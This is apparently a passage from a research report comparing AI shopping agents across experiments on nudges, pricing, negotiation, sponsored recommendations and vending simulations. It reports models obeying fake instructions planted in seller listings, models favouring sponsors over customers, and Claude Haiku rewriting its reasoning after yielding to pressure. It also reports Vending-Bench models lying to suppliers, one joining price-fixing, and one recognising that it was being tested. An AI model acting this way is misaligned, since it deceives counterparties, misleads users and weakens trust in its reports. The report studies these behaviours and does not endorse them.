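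Sellers could still gain by rewriting their listings. The researchers had a model edit one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing any features. Three-quarters of the edits made no statistically significant difference, but one raised a mousepad's share of GPT-4.1's purchases by almost 22 percentage points.

### Nudges and model tier

ACES tested only one or two tiers from each vendor. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* covers 17 models, including both large and small models from several families. Its researchers, most of them at MIT, built ABxLab, software that alters each web page before an agent reads it. They used it for more than 80,000 runs in a test shop.

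In each run, the agent has two product pages open in separate tabs and puts one product in the cart. In some runs, ABxLab adds a nudge below one product's title. A nudge is a way of presenting options that steers a choice without removing any of them. The experiment used ten, including "This product is a best seller!" and "Buy 1 Get 1 Free". The researchers tested 50 pairs of products with their real prices and ratings, then repeated the experiment with pairs that had equal ratings, and again after making the prices equal too.

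Thirty people each made 50 choices between the original pairs. A higher rating raised their chance of choosing a product by 5 percentage points, a lower price by 9.4 and a nudge by 9.9. Only the nudge's effect was statistically distinguishable from zero. For 14 of the 17 models, a higher rating raised the chance by about 30 to 80 points. The average effect of order, price, rating and nudges was about 7 points for people, 13 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 31 for Claude Sonnet 4. Every other model fell between the two Claude models.

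That average combines good reasons for choosing a product with bad ones. On it, the small Claude model was the hardest to influence and the larger one the easiest, which looks like the reverse of the No Hacks result. The table separates the good reasons from the bad for the six families with more than one size, with the largest model first in each. Each figure is the percentage-point change in the chance that a model chose a product. The price column comes from pairs with equal ratings, and the other two columns from pairs with equal ratings and prices. A negative figure under "viewed first" means the model favoured the second product.

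| Model | Viewed first | Cheaper | Nudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −5.1 | +75.5 | +53.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | −27.0 | +50.1 | +25.2 |
| GPT-5 Nano | −43.9 | +50.2 | +11.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | −13.6 | +61.7 | +57.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | −34.9 | −6.4 | +41.5 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +92.7 | +1.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | −39.5 | +53.1 | +62.1 |
| GPT-4o Mini | −50.5 | +51.9 | +11.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −23.5 | +20.4 | +55.9 |
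| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −42.7 | +13.3 | −5.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −47.4 | +75.1 | +55.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −50.5 | +55.2 | +35.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −12.8 | +93.2 | +9.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +8.5 | +59.5 | +8.7 |

In every family, the largest model responded more to price and to nudges than the smaller models did. It also responded less to order, except in the Llama family, where neither model's order effect was distinguishable from zero. Some of these differences are tiny, such as the one between GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini on price, but the overall pattern is clear. Larger models based their choices more on the content of the pages, including what the seller had added.

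Small models can ignore nudges without being careful. GPT-4.1 Nano ignored them because it bought the first product almost every time, whatever the page said, so it would buy a fake deal in about half of shuffled pairs. Following a nudge can also be reasonable. When two products have the same price and rating, "best seller" is at least some information, and "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" is a real saving if the shop honours it. That offer had the second-largest effect of the ten nudges, after a claim that the review site Wirecutter had made the product its top pick.

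Among the three companies in the No Hacks test, a model's tier mattered more than its vendor. With equal prices and ratings, a nudge moved Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 by 53 to 56 points, but within the GPT-5 family the effect ranged from 53 points down to 12. The three GPT-5 models were released together, so they make a cleaner comparison between tiers than Sonnet 4 and the older Claude 3.5 Haiku.

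Llama 4 is the only model family in the table whose sizes are public. Maverick has 400 billion parameters and Scout has 109 billion, although both use only 17 billion at a time. Nudges hardly changed either model's picks, so the two provide no evidence of a link between a model's size and how much nudges affect it.

The customer's stated preferences could override much of this. In a further experiment with six models, telling them that the user distrusted expert recommendations almost eliminated the effect of nudges, and telling them that the user was on a tight budget made price dominate instead. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* describes such preferences as acting almost like hard rules, so stating them would be an easy form of protection for customers who know in advance what to ask for.

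### A seller's sentence against a real price

*A Cue's Hidden Price* comes closest to reproducing a fake deal, in which a buyer pays too much because of something the seller wrote. In 113,472 runs, it showed models two products with the same specifications and ratings, but added a sales sentence to one and raised that product's price by up to 26%. It tested a stronger and a weaker model from each of four vendors.

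They also ran a control with no sales sentence, in which one of two otherwise identical products cost 10% more. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet each chose the more expensive one in 1% of runs, Claude Haiku in 18%, and GPT-4o mini in 35%. Amazon's small Nova Micro chose it in 44%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B picked whichever product came first in about 97% of runs.

This result is the best evidence in these experiments that larger models shop better, because it held for both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and the right answer was obvious. It also suggests another explanation for Haiku's purchases in the No Hacks test. If Haiku sometimes overpays when nobody is trying to trick it, some of its fake-deal purchases may have been ordinary mistakes about price that had little to do with the false discount. A tester could check this by running the same scenarios without the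 discount claim.

The results for the sales sentences were more complicated. The table shows how much more a product could cost, in percent, before the model chose it only half the time.

| Sentence or claim | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best seller, over 10,000 customers | 12.9 | 10.4 | 1.8 | 9.8 |
| #1 best seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
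| Recommended by experts | 19.8 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 9 out of 10 buyers keep it | 22.3 | 1.6 | 7.6 | 9.3 |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |

On a $130 pair of headphones, the claim about 10,000 customers offset a price difference of about $17 for GPT-4o, $13 for Haiku and $2 for Sonnet. If the pair with the claim cost $8 more, Haiku would usually buy it and Sonnet usually wouldn't. This difference between Haiku and Sonnet resembles the gap between Haiku and Opus, but it nearly disappeared when the seller claimed 100,000 customers. OpenAI's models showed the reverse order, with the larger one accepting a higher premium for four of the five claims.

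These percentages depend on how much price affects a model's choices, as well as on how much the sentence does. A model whose choices barely depend on price will accept a large premium for a weak claim, so the researchers warn against using the figures to rank models. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet can be compared more safely, since both almost always chose the cheaper product in the control. These two vendors' models differed considerably, with Sonnet accepting a lower premium for every claim. Sonnet also avoided products with a scarcity warning, choosing them in only 19% of runs at equal prices, compared with 95% for GPT-4o.

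The experiment used only six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines, so the exact percentages could change with other products. The control result is more reliable than the table because its gaps are so wide.

### Unit prices and the cost of looking

In these experiments, the information the model needed was on the page or in an open tab. Real shops often put it behind another click, and a model may not look for it. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment on this by Wadi and Ma. They tested eight models in Tool-Lab, a simulated shop where a model has to request each piece of information it wants about a product before choosing.

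The products were packs of coffee, and the best choice was the one with the lowest price by weight. Suppose a 250-gram bag costs $7.50 and a 400-gram bag costs $10.80. The unit prices are:

$7.50 ÷ 0.25 kg = $30 per kilogram

$10.80 ÷ 0.4 kg = $27 per kilogram

The larger bag is 10% cheaper by weight. For two kilograms of coffee, a customer would pay $60 for eight small bags or $54 for five large ones. A model that retrieves only the prices, $7.50 and $10.80, may well choose the small bag. It needs both weights to do the simple division that gives the price per gram.

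Wadi and Ma varied the wording of the request, which either asked for the lowest price by weight or was vaguer, and the charge for each inspection, which was either nothing or a simulated $10. With the vague request, the models chose the best unit price in 89% of runs when inspections were free and 29% when they cost $10. With the specific request, the share fell only from 94% to 83%. When the request was vague and inspections weren't free, the models often didn't check the package weight. They also skipped the cents, which Tool-Lab kept in a separate field from the dollars. Some still skipped the weight after the researchers put dollars and cents together.

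Skipping the weight may be reasonable when each look costs $10. In the coffee example, checking both weights would cost $20, and the larger bag saves only $1.20 compared with the same amount of coffee from small bags. A person who really had to pay the charge might stop looking too. But the models usually looked when given the specific request, even though the charge was the same. They could find the best price but needed to be told that it mattered.

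Nordqvist reports that results differed by model but gives only averages, so they offer no evidence about size or vendor. They do show how much the test setup can matter. With a vague request, adding the $10 charge for opening a page lowered the success rate by 60 points without any change of model, as much as the gap between Opus and Haiku in Manic's fake-deal test. Commercial agents don't pay this charge, but developers may save time and money by limiting how many pages an agent opens. If spotting a fake deal takes one more search, such a limit could make a good model seem easy to fool.

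### Suggested prices in the prompt

A false "was" price may also work as an anchor, a number that pulls later estimates towards it. Cohen and Hage-Youssef's July 2026 study, *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, measured this effect in two recent small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. The models played a pricing expert rather than a shopper. They read a brief with a product's costs and other financial details, then recommended what the company should charge.

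Across 350,000 recommendations, the researchers suggested prices, some sensible and some absurd. The lowest was $10 for a product that cost $12 to make, and the highest was $160. They attributed each suggestion to an intern, a manager or a well-known consulting firm, and gave it either before the model answered or afterwards, as a challenge.

Haiku and GPT-5.4 Mini both gave less weight to a suggestion as it became less plausible. Haiku generally followed suggestions more closely when they came from a more prestigious source. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the source mattered mainly when the suggested price matched the model's own recommendation.

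The two models differed most when the user pushed back. After a single follow-up that repeated the suggested price, Haiku often changed its recommendation to match that price almost exactly, except at the most implausible prices. It then rewrote its reasoning as though it had reached the new price independently. When the researchers kept asking the models to reconsider, Haiku accepted many prices it had first resisted, while GPT-5.4 Mini continued to reject most prices that made no economic sense.

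Haiku was also much better at resisting an absurdly low price than an absurdly high one. In conversations that were still unresolved, it held out after repeated pressure 87% of the time at $10 but only 19% at $160. One likely reason is that the brief set a clear lower limit, the $12 cost, but no equally clear upper limit. A shopper who sees "was $300" has a similar difficulty, because the page rarely contains anything that rules that price out.

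Even so, the study only weakly supports Haiku's poor result in the No Hacks test. The study's largest effects came from a user who kept insisting, whereas a seller's "was" price usually appears once and nobody argues for it. The risk is greater when a customer already believes a misleading offer and asks the agent to confirm that it's a bargain.

Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini are both inexpensive models from the lower part of their vendors' ranges, but Haiku yielded to pressure far more readily. Being a low-tier model therefore doesn't necessarily make a model easy to pressure. Cohen and Hage-Youssef didn't test a larger model from either company, so the study can't show whether Opus would have resisted the pressure that Haiku yielded to.

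### Three Claude models and 20 products

In Manic's Shopify test, published three weeks before the fake-deal article, the three Claude models each favoured a different product, even though they come from the same vendor.

Models from different vendors often disagree like this. In ACES, Claude Sonnet 4 picked one Fitbit model in 45% of its fitness watch runs, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it in about 25%. But models can have different favourites and still make similar choices. If Manic divided the 1,980 Shopify runs equally, each model made 660 choices. Suppose one model chose its favourite 30% of the time and its second choice 28%. The standard error of that two-point lead is about three points, so chance could have reversed the order. In a study by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reported in EconoTimes' *Shopping agents often pick the same products, a16z study finds*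 (2026), an agent's pick matched that of at least one other agent 73% of the time.

The three Claude models could have different favourites and still all choose well, because several of the 20 ordinary products may be reasonable purchases, and people would disagree about them too. The order of the listings could also explain the different picks. If every run showed the products in the same order, and the models' position effects differed as much as those in ACES, the models could have rated the products identically and still picked three different ones.

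## Experiments in which someone else gains from a bad purchase

Real shopping agents deal with sellers who earn more when a customer overpays, and the company that runs the agent may also earn more. In the experiments on product choice, nobody haggled with the model and no sponsor paid for its recommendation. Several research groups have built such incentives into their tests, and one group compared Claude Opus directly with Claude Haiku.

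### Opus against Haiku in Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic let Claude models trade the belongings of 69 employees in its San Francisco office, an experiment it published in April 2026 as Project Deal. Claude first interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Those answers became the instructions for the volunteer's agent, which had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings and haggled in the office Slack, and nobody could step in once trading began.

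The agents traded the same goods in four parallel markets. Opus 4.5 represented everyone in two of them. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real, and the volunteers didn't learn which until they had rated the results. They then handed over the goods from its 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total.

People got Opus or Haiku at random, so the quality of their belongings and the instructions they gave can't explain a consistent difference between the two models. Like the No Hacks test, though, the design doesn't separate the effect of a model's size from the effect of its training.

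Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. To compare prices, the researchers took all 782 sales in the four markets and estimated how much the price of the same item changed with the models involved. In simplified form, the result was:

price = price between two Haiku agents + $2.68 if Opus sells − $2.45 if Opus buys

If two Haiku agents would trade an item for $20, a Haiku buyer would pay an Opus seller $22.68, and an Opus buyer would pay a Haiku seller $17.55. Two Opus agents would trade it for $20.23, because their advantages nearly cancel out. The average price across the markets was $20.05, so having Haiku instead of Opus cost a buyer about 12% of the price of a typical purchase.

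The gap was much larger for some items. The same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and got $65 after several agents bid for it. Haiku asked $40 and accepted $35.

Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers $24.18 on average, compared with $18.63 in deals between two Opus agents. That $5.55 difference is more than twice the $2.45 estimated for the same item, probably because the two groups of deals involved different goods. Even $2.45 may be too high, because the agents chose which deals to pursue and Opus may have found better opportunities.

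The people with the weaker agent hardly noticed. They rated each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. They saw the results of all four markets before answering. An ordinary customer sees only one, and would find it even harder to tell that an agent had overpaid.

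Some volunteers told their agents to negotiate hard, but this didn't make up for a weaker model. Those agents paid no less for what they bought, and they got no significantly better prices for what they sold once the researchers allowed for higher asking prices.

Anthropic was testing its own models and charges more for Opus, so it had an interest in finding that Opus was worth the money. But it published the statistical details, and it reported that customers can't tell the difference, which does little to promote Opus. The volunteers were colleagues, and some asked their agents to be nice. The goods were real, and nobody was running a fake shop.

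A 12% difference in price is compatible with the larger gap in the No Hacks test, in which Opus never bought the fake deal and Haiku bought it 60% of the time. A small difference in what two models will pay can produce a large gap in purchases at a single price.

### Bargaining and model size

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) provides better evidence about size, because it compared six models from one family, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with published sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The models bargained against one another as buyers and sellers, and then against DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators in the study. Larger models negotiated better.

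The seller's model affected the outcome much more than the buyer's did. A customer who pays for a better agent may therefore gain less than a shop that does the same. In Project Deal, however, Opus was worth about as much to a buyer as to a seller.

Other bargaining experiments found a weaker link between model size and bargaining performance, or none. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), larger models did not consistently negotiate better, and buyers of every size did worse when the seller had a monopoly. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), OpenAI models bargained over supplies for a retailer. When the researchers doubled the retail price, leaving more profit to share, the buyer's share stayed fairly stable with the flagship model but rose with GPT-5 mini and especially GPT-4o mini. The more capable model tended towards an even split, although a buyer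 would want its agent to win a larger share.

An agent that bargains well wouldn't necessarily protect a customer from a fake deal. It could negotiate the price of a pair of counterfeit headphones down from $9 to $7 and then buy them.

### Dishonest sellers in a simulated market

Buyers in a Microsoft experiment faced sellers who lied. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which some agents shopped for customers and others represented businesses. The businesses were invented Mexican restaurants and building contractors, up to 300 of them for 100 customers. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent had to search for suitable businesses, ask them questions, collect offers and pay for one.

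The researchers scored each purchase with a simple formula:

benefit = value × fit − price

Value is twice the average price of the items the customer wants. Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. The lowest price can therefore be the worst choice, as with a fake deal. Suppose the meal costs $20 on average, so its value is $40. A suitable restaurant charging $18 gives a benefit of $22. A restaurant charging $15 without the required live music gives a loss of $15, because its fit is 0.

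GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the software gave them only the three best-matching businesses. The models did worse with longer lists of search results. When the list grew from three to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

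Every model chose the first proposal it received in 60% to 100% of cases and rarely took the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first proposal every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1, which was the most willing to consider alternatives when hiring contractors, chose the first 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. For the leading models, the order in which offers arrived mattered more than the order of search results, which had little effect.

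Accepting the first adequate offer does no harm if the others are no better, but it lets a seller compete on speed instead of price. If the shop with the $90 headphones replies first, an agent that stops there will miss the pair at $75.

In the tests of dishonesty, Bansal and colleagues had a business put false claims in its description, including invented awards, made-up satisfied customers and alarming statements about competitors. The most aggressive descriptions contained fake instructions to the buyer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the manipulation, though the strongest fake instructions had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market.

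GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, were much easier to mislead. Fake instructions often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business. Invented awards and popularity claims also worked well on the two small models.

Each vendor in the No Hacks test had a model that resisted dishonest sellers, and OpenAI also had two that didn't. Size explains the failures of the small open models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash came from a low-priced tier and did well, while GPT-4o had been OpenAI's main model and did badly. GPT-4o was older than the three models that resisted, so newer training may have helped them, but it can't be the whole explanation because GPT-OSS-20B came out after GPT-4.1. The only Claude models in the study were versions of Sonnet, so the results don't show how Opus and Haiku compare.

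A low rate of payments to dishonest businesses doesn't necessarily show good judgement. Qwen3-14B made very few such payments, but it often stopped before paying anyone, and at other times it bought far too much. The much smaller Qwen3-4B completed its purchases, so it had more chances to fall for a false claim.

### Sponsored flights

The company that runs a shopping agent can also profit from a bad recommendation. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), a team from Princeton and the University of Washington, tested how models handle that conflict. They gave 23 models the role of travel assistant on a flight-booking site and told them to favour three sponsoring airlines. A customer then asked for a flight to Mumbai. The model could recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or a similar one from another airline for $500 to $699.

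Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The researchers described some customers as having high-paying jobs, such as neurosurgeon or law-firm attorney, and others as having low-paying jobs, such as warehouse or fast-food worker. When the customer had a low-paying job, only eight models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it to these customers in 80% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 27% and Gemini 3 Pro in none.

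These models could see both prices, so they didn't have to detect a trick. The test measures whether a model puts the site owner's interests or the customer's first when the two conflict. A model could recognise every fake deal and still recommend an overpriced flight because its instructions favoured the airline.

Reasoning raised the rate of sponsored recommendations to well-off customers by an average of 17.5 percentage points. For poorer customers, the rate fell by an average of 9 points, with a margin of error of 10.5, so the fall could be due to chance. A likely explanation is that reasoning gives a model more opportunity to take into account what the customer can afford.

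The effect was clearer in a version of the test that stated the customer's funds and the site's commission. The table gives the estimated rate of sponsored recommendations when both amounts were average, for models from the three vendors in the No Hacks test. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro have estimates only with reasoning.

| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | – |
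| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 72% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 90% | 97% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33% | 93% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 93% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 84% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58% | 87% |

Turning on reasoning lowered Sonnet 4's rate by 64 points, more than the gap between Opus and Haiku in the No Hacks test. Opus's rate probably depends on reasoning too. In the main experiment, Opus almost never recommended the sponsored flight with reasoning on, so its 27% average for poorer customers implies a rate of about 54% with reasoning off. If Manic ran Opus with reasoning and Haiku without it, that could explain much of the difference between them.

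Reasoning helped the larger models most. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini did almost equally badly without it, at 93% and 98%, but reasoning lowered GPT-5.1's rate to 33% and GPT-5 Mini's only to 93%. This suggests that small models may gain little from reasoning, even when it helps larger ones. These two models came out within months of each other, so they make a fairer comparison between tiers than Opus 4.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, which is about 20 months older.

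That seems to contradict *DECEPTICON*, in which models became easier to manipulate when they reasoned more. But a dark pattern gives a model misleading information to reason about, whereas both prices in the flight test are honest, so longer reasoning about $600 and $1,350 is likely to favour the cheaper flight. A false "was" price falls between the two cases, because the misleading figure appears beside the real asking price.

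Wu and colleagues also compared models within each of seven families. More advanced models treated customers much better in the Claude and Gemini families, slightly better in the GPT family, and worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families. The researchers describe this as an effect of scale, but their comparisons mix size with age. The Claude series runs from Claude 3 Haiku through Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.5, so each model is both newer and from a higher tier than the last. Two of the three Llama models have the same number of parameters, 70 billion.

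Older and weaker models sometimes recommended the sponsored ticket even when the customer could afford only the cheaper one. In these cases, models recommended the sponsored ticket 21.4% of the time on average, but Claude 3 Haiku did so 82.3% of the time.

Most models changed their recommendations when the instructions told them to act only in the customer's interests. In response, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often in nearly every condition, frequently above 90% of the time. Opus 4.5 with extended thinking turned off recommended it much less often, even when the instructions told it to serve the booking site.

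Opus stood out most when the sponsor was a payday lender, a company that makes short-term loans at very high cost. The researchers told ten models to promote such lenders when this would benefit the user, then presented the models with users who had money problems. Opus 4.5 recommended the lenders at most 1% of the time, while the other nine did so at least 60% of the time. Opus was also alone near zero in the No Hacks ranking. The payday lender result suggests that something in Anthropic's training is responsible, because other vendors' large models didn't behave the same way.

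Opus 4.5 was less careful about disclosure. In another test, customers asked to book a specific unsponsored flight. When Opus mentioned a sponsored alternative, it left out the sponsorship at least 95% of the time, but it never hid the price or described the alternative as better.

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the main flight test on ten open-weight models and two from OpenAI, with 100 trials each. Model size didn't predict how often a model recommended the sponsored flight. Qwen3.5-9B recommended it 81% of the time, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model 73%, and OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model 48%. Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini had the lowest rate, at 17%. GPT-4o's rate was 45%, well below the original results, and the researchers suspect that OpenAI had changed the model in the meantime.

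They also found that small errors in a test setup could produce very different results. Both studies used a second model to classify the answers. In one early attempt, Maier and colleagues kept that model's responses too short, and they measured a sponsored recommendation rate of 4.7% when they expected about 65%.

Customers could defend themselves by asking for a neutral comparison table before the recommendation. This request, about 30 tokens long, cut the average rate from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open-weight models and from 53% to zero for the OpenAI models. It probably worked because a table puts the two prices side by side, which suggests that the models could compare them all along. The same request might help against the $90 headphones if the agent has found the $75 listing, but it wouldn't help if the agent had only the seller's figures.

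### A year with a vending machine

Opus does less well in a test where it has to make money. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine, and measures how much money it has after a year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, orders stock and sets prices. According to Epoch AI's description of the test, some suppliers are adversarial and deliveries can go wrong.

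The balances below come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). Each model in the title completed the year six times.

| Model | Average final balance | Compared with Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | +68% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | +56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | +21% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | +14% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | +4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | – |
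| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | −41% |

GPT-6 Sol finished with 56% more money than Opus 5.5, and its year of work cost $104 in vendor fees, compared with $476 for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 also earned $1,947 less than the older Opus 5. That decline may be luck, because there were so few attempts and the leaderboard lists a margin of $2,094 for Opus 5 alone.

A vendor's top model was not always its best trader. OpenAI's top model, Astra, narrowly beat Sol, but Anthropic's most expensive model, Fable 5.1, made about half as much as Opus 5, from the tier below.

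Opus 5.5 also lied to suppliers about prices. In one case, it multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower amounts. In another, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the invented price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its text at the time, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

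Giving a seller an invented price history is like showing a shopper a false "was" price, since both provide a made-up figure to compare the offer with. Opus 5.5 evidently knew how such a figure influences a negotiation, which could help it recognise one in a shop. But it might still not check the seller's figures when it was the customer.

Other models were also dishonest. Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers and hid duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for and was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had caught lying to suppliers. GPT-6 Astra made the most money without lying, so a high score didn't require deception. In a version of the test where several models compete, Opus 5.5 improved on Opus 5, which had proposed or joined price-fixing schemes in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times and always rejected it.

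Earning money in this test and refusing fake deals are different abilities. A model's final balance reflects a year of decisions about stock, prices and suppliers, so one mistake among hundreds of good choices can have little effect on it. Suppose a cautious model is never cheated by a supplier but pays $1.35 for each soda, while a bolder one loses $300 to a fraud but otherwise pays $1.00 per soda. After 5,000 sodas, the bolder model is $1,450 ahead, even though the cautious one has the better record on fake deals.

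A model can also lose money by being too suspicious. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth after recognising that it was in a test and recalling details of the paper that described the test. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It also haggled weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices.

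In a shopping test, the same suspicion could improve a model's score. An obviously fake deal looks like a test question, and a model may refuse it because it recognises the test. If so, Opus's zero might overstate how carefully it would shop on a real website, where a misleading offer is one listing among many and nothing suggests that anyone is checking.

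## Tests of shopping agents that consumers can use

ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's personal agent Muse are finished products that combine a language model with a search system, data from shops and sometimes a way to pay. Each of these parts can stop a fake deal or let it through. Manic ranked the models themselves, and Claude Opus was the only one of the nine that never bought the fake deal. A product built on a high-ranking model may still shop poorly because of its other parts.

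### What the other parts do

A model can choose only from the shops that the search system finds, so a search that leaves out fake stores protects customers even if the model is easy to fool, but leaving them out is hard to do well. *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (Focal News, 2026) reports that the data company Spokeo had found 65 stores imitating 60 brands by November 15, and that its co-founder Harrison Tang said new ones appear too fast for platforms to keep up. Some checks don't need a language model. For example, one fake Converse shop had added extra words to the brand's web address, which ordinary software could catch by comparing the address with a list of official ones.

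If the product data come only from the seller, the model has nothing to check a false "was" price against. A shopping tool can fix this by giving the model a price history or prices from other shops.

Payment checks mostly address risks other than fake deals. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, described in Axios' *Visa preps for AI holiday shoppers, agentic commerce* (2025), helps retailers distinguish legitimate shopping agents from malicious bots, but it doesn't vet the offers. A payment company could block a known fake store, but it would have no reason to stop a real shop from selling real headphones at a bad price. PYMNTS's *Visa Says Payment Choice Keeps High-Value Shoppers at Checkout* suggests that customers may need spending limits before they trust agents to buy. A $100 limit would cap the loss but still allow the overpriced pair at $90 and the counterfeit pair at $9.

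The customer is the last safeguard, if the product requires their confirmation before it pays. A confirmation screen that only repeats "70% off" may reassure them, but the problem is obvious if the screen also shows the same headphones at $75.

Suppose the search brings up a fake deal in a share *s* of shopping tasks, the model picks it in a share *f* of those, and the customer approves a share *c* of those picks. The customer then buys a fake deal in this share of all tasks:

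*s* × *f* × *c*

A product with a weaker model can be safer if its search brings up fewer fake deals. For example, one product's model might pick 60% of fake deals, but its search brings one up in only 4% of tasks. Another product's model might pick only 20%, but its search brings one up in 15% of tasks. If customers approve everything, so *c* is 1, they buy a fake deal in 2.4% of tasks with the first product and 3% with the second. A model that never accepted any fake deal would be safe with any search system, but Opus's zero acceptance rate applies only to offers like the one Manic planted. The three shares also affect one another, because a model is more likely to spot an inflated price if the search has found other listings.

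### Visa's test of 22 models

On November 5, 2026, Visa (2026) published a shopping test of 22 models from 12 developers. It tests models rather than finished products, and covers the conversation with the customer and the choice of what to buy, but not the payment.

The tasks involve buying a TV, a laptop or a hair appliance. In *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, Roberts (2026) explains that a second AI agent plays the customer, with a list of requirements. For a TV, these might include Dolby Vision, a 30-day return period and compatibility with a child's games console. The customer mentions some of them at the start, and the model has to ask about the rest. A model passes if it buys a suitable product after learning enough to justify the choice, so a lucky guess doesn't count. If nothing suitable is on sale, it should buy nothing.

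Each model tried 15 scenarios three times, for 45 runs per model. The models failed 42.8% of runs. A version of the announcement released in Taiwan a week later gives a failure rate of 43.4% (蘇, 2026, *Visa 首創業界 「AI 智慧購物評測」*).

A version of Google's Gemini (Roberts calls it "Aragon 4", presumably Gemini 4 Argon) and a version of Meta's Muse shared first place with 82%, or about 37 passes in 45 runs. A Claude model came third with 76% (about 34 passes), and an OpenAI model came sixth with 64% (about 29). Luck could easily explain the three-run gap between Claude and the leaders. The eight-run gap between the OpenAI model and the leaders is about the largest that chance would explain.

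The five models that cost the most to run passed 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for the five cheapest. Higher tiers may shop better, but the cost of a run also depends on the length of the conversation, so a model of any size that asks more questions costs more and learns more about the customer. According to 蘇, the five models that uncovered the most requirements passed 68% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest.

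The same model often passed a scenario on one attempt and failed it on another. Models passed all three attempts in only 33% of model-scenario combinations. If each attempt had independently had a 56.6% chance of success, the figure would have been 18%, so some combinations were reliably easier than others. Even so, a customer whose agent bought the right TV once has limited reason to expect it to do so again.

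In 53% of the failed runs, or roughly 23% of all runs, the model still made a purchase, either buying something unsuitable or buying before it knew enough. This result is the most relevant to fake deals, although the published descriptions of the test don't mention fake deals. A model that buys without the facts it needs may also skip the search that would reveal a better price.

Visa's own test makes it hard to accept a claim its chief product and strategy officer made two months earlier. In September, Forestell (2026) wrote that the capability of AI models, which could already find products "quite well", was not the obstacle. Visa sells payment services for shopping agents and benefits if people use them more.

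### Risky stores in chatbot answers

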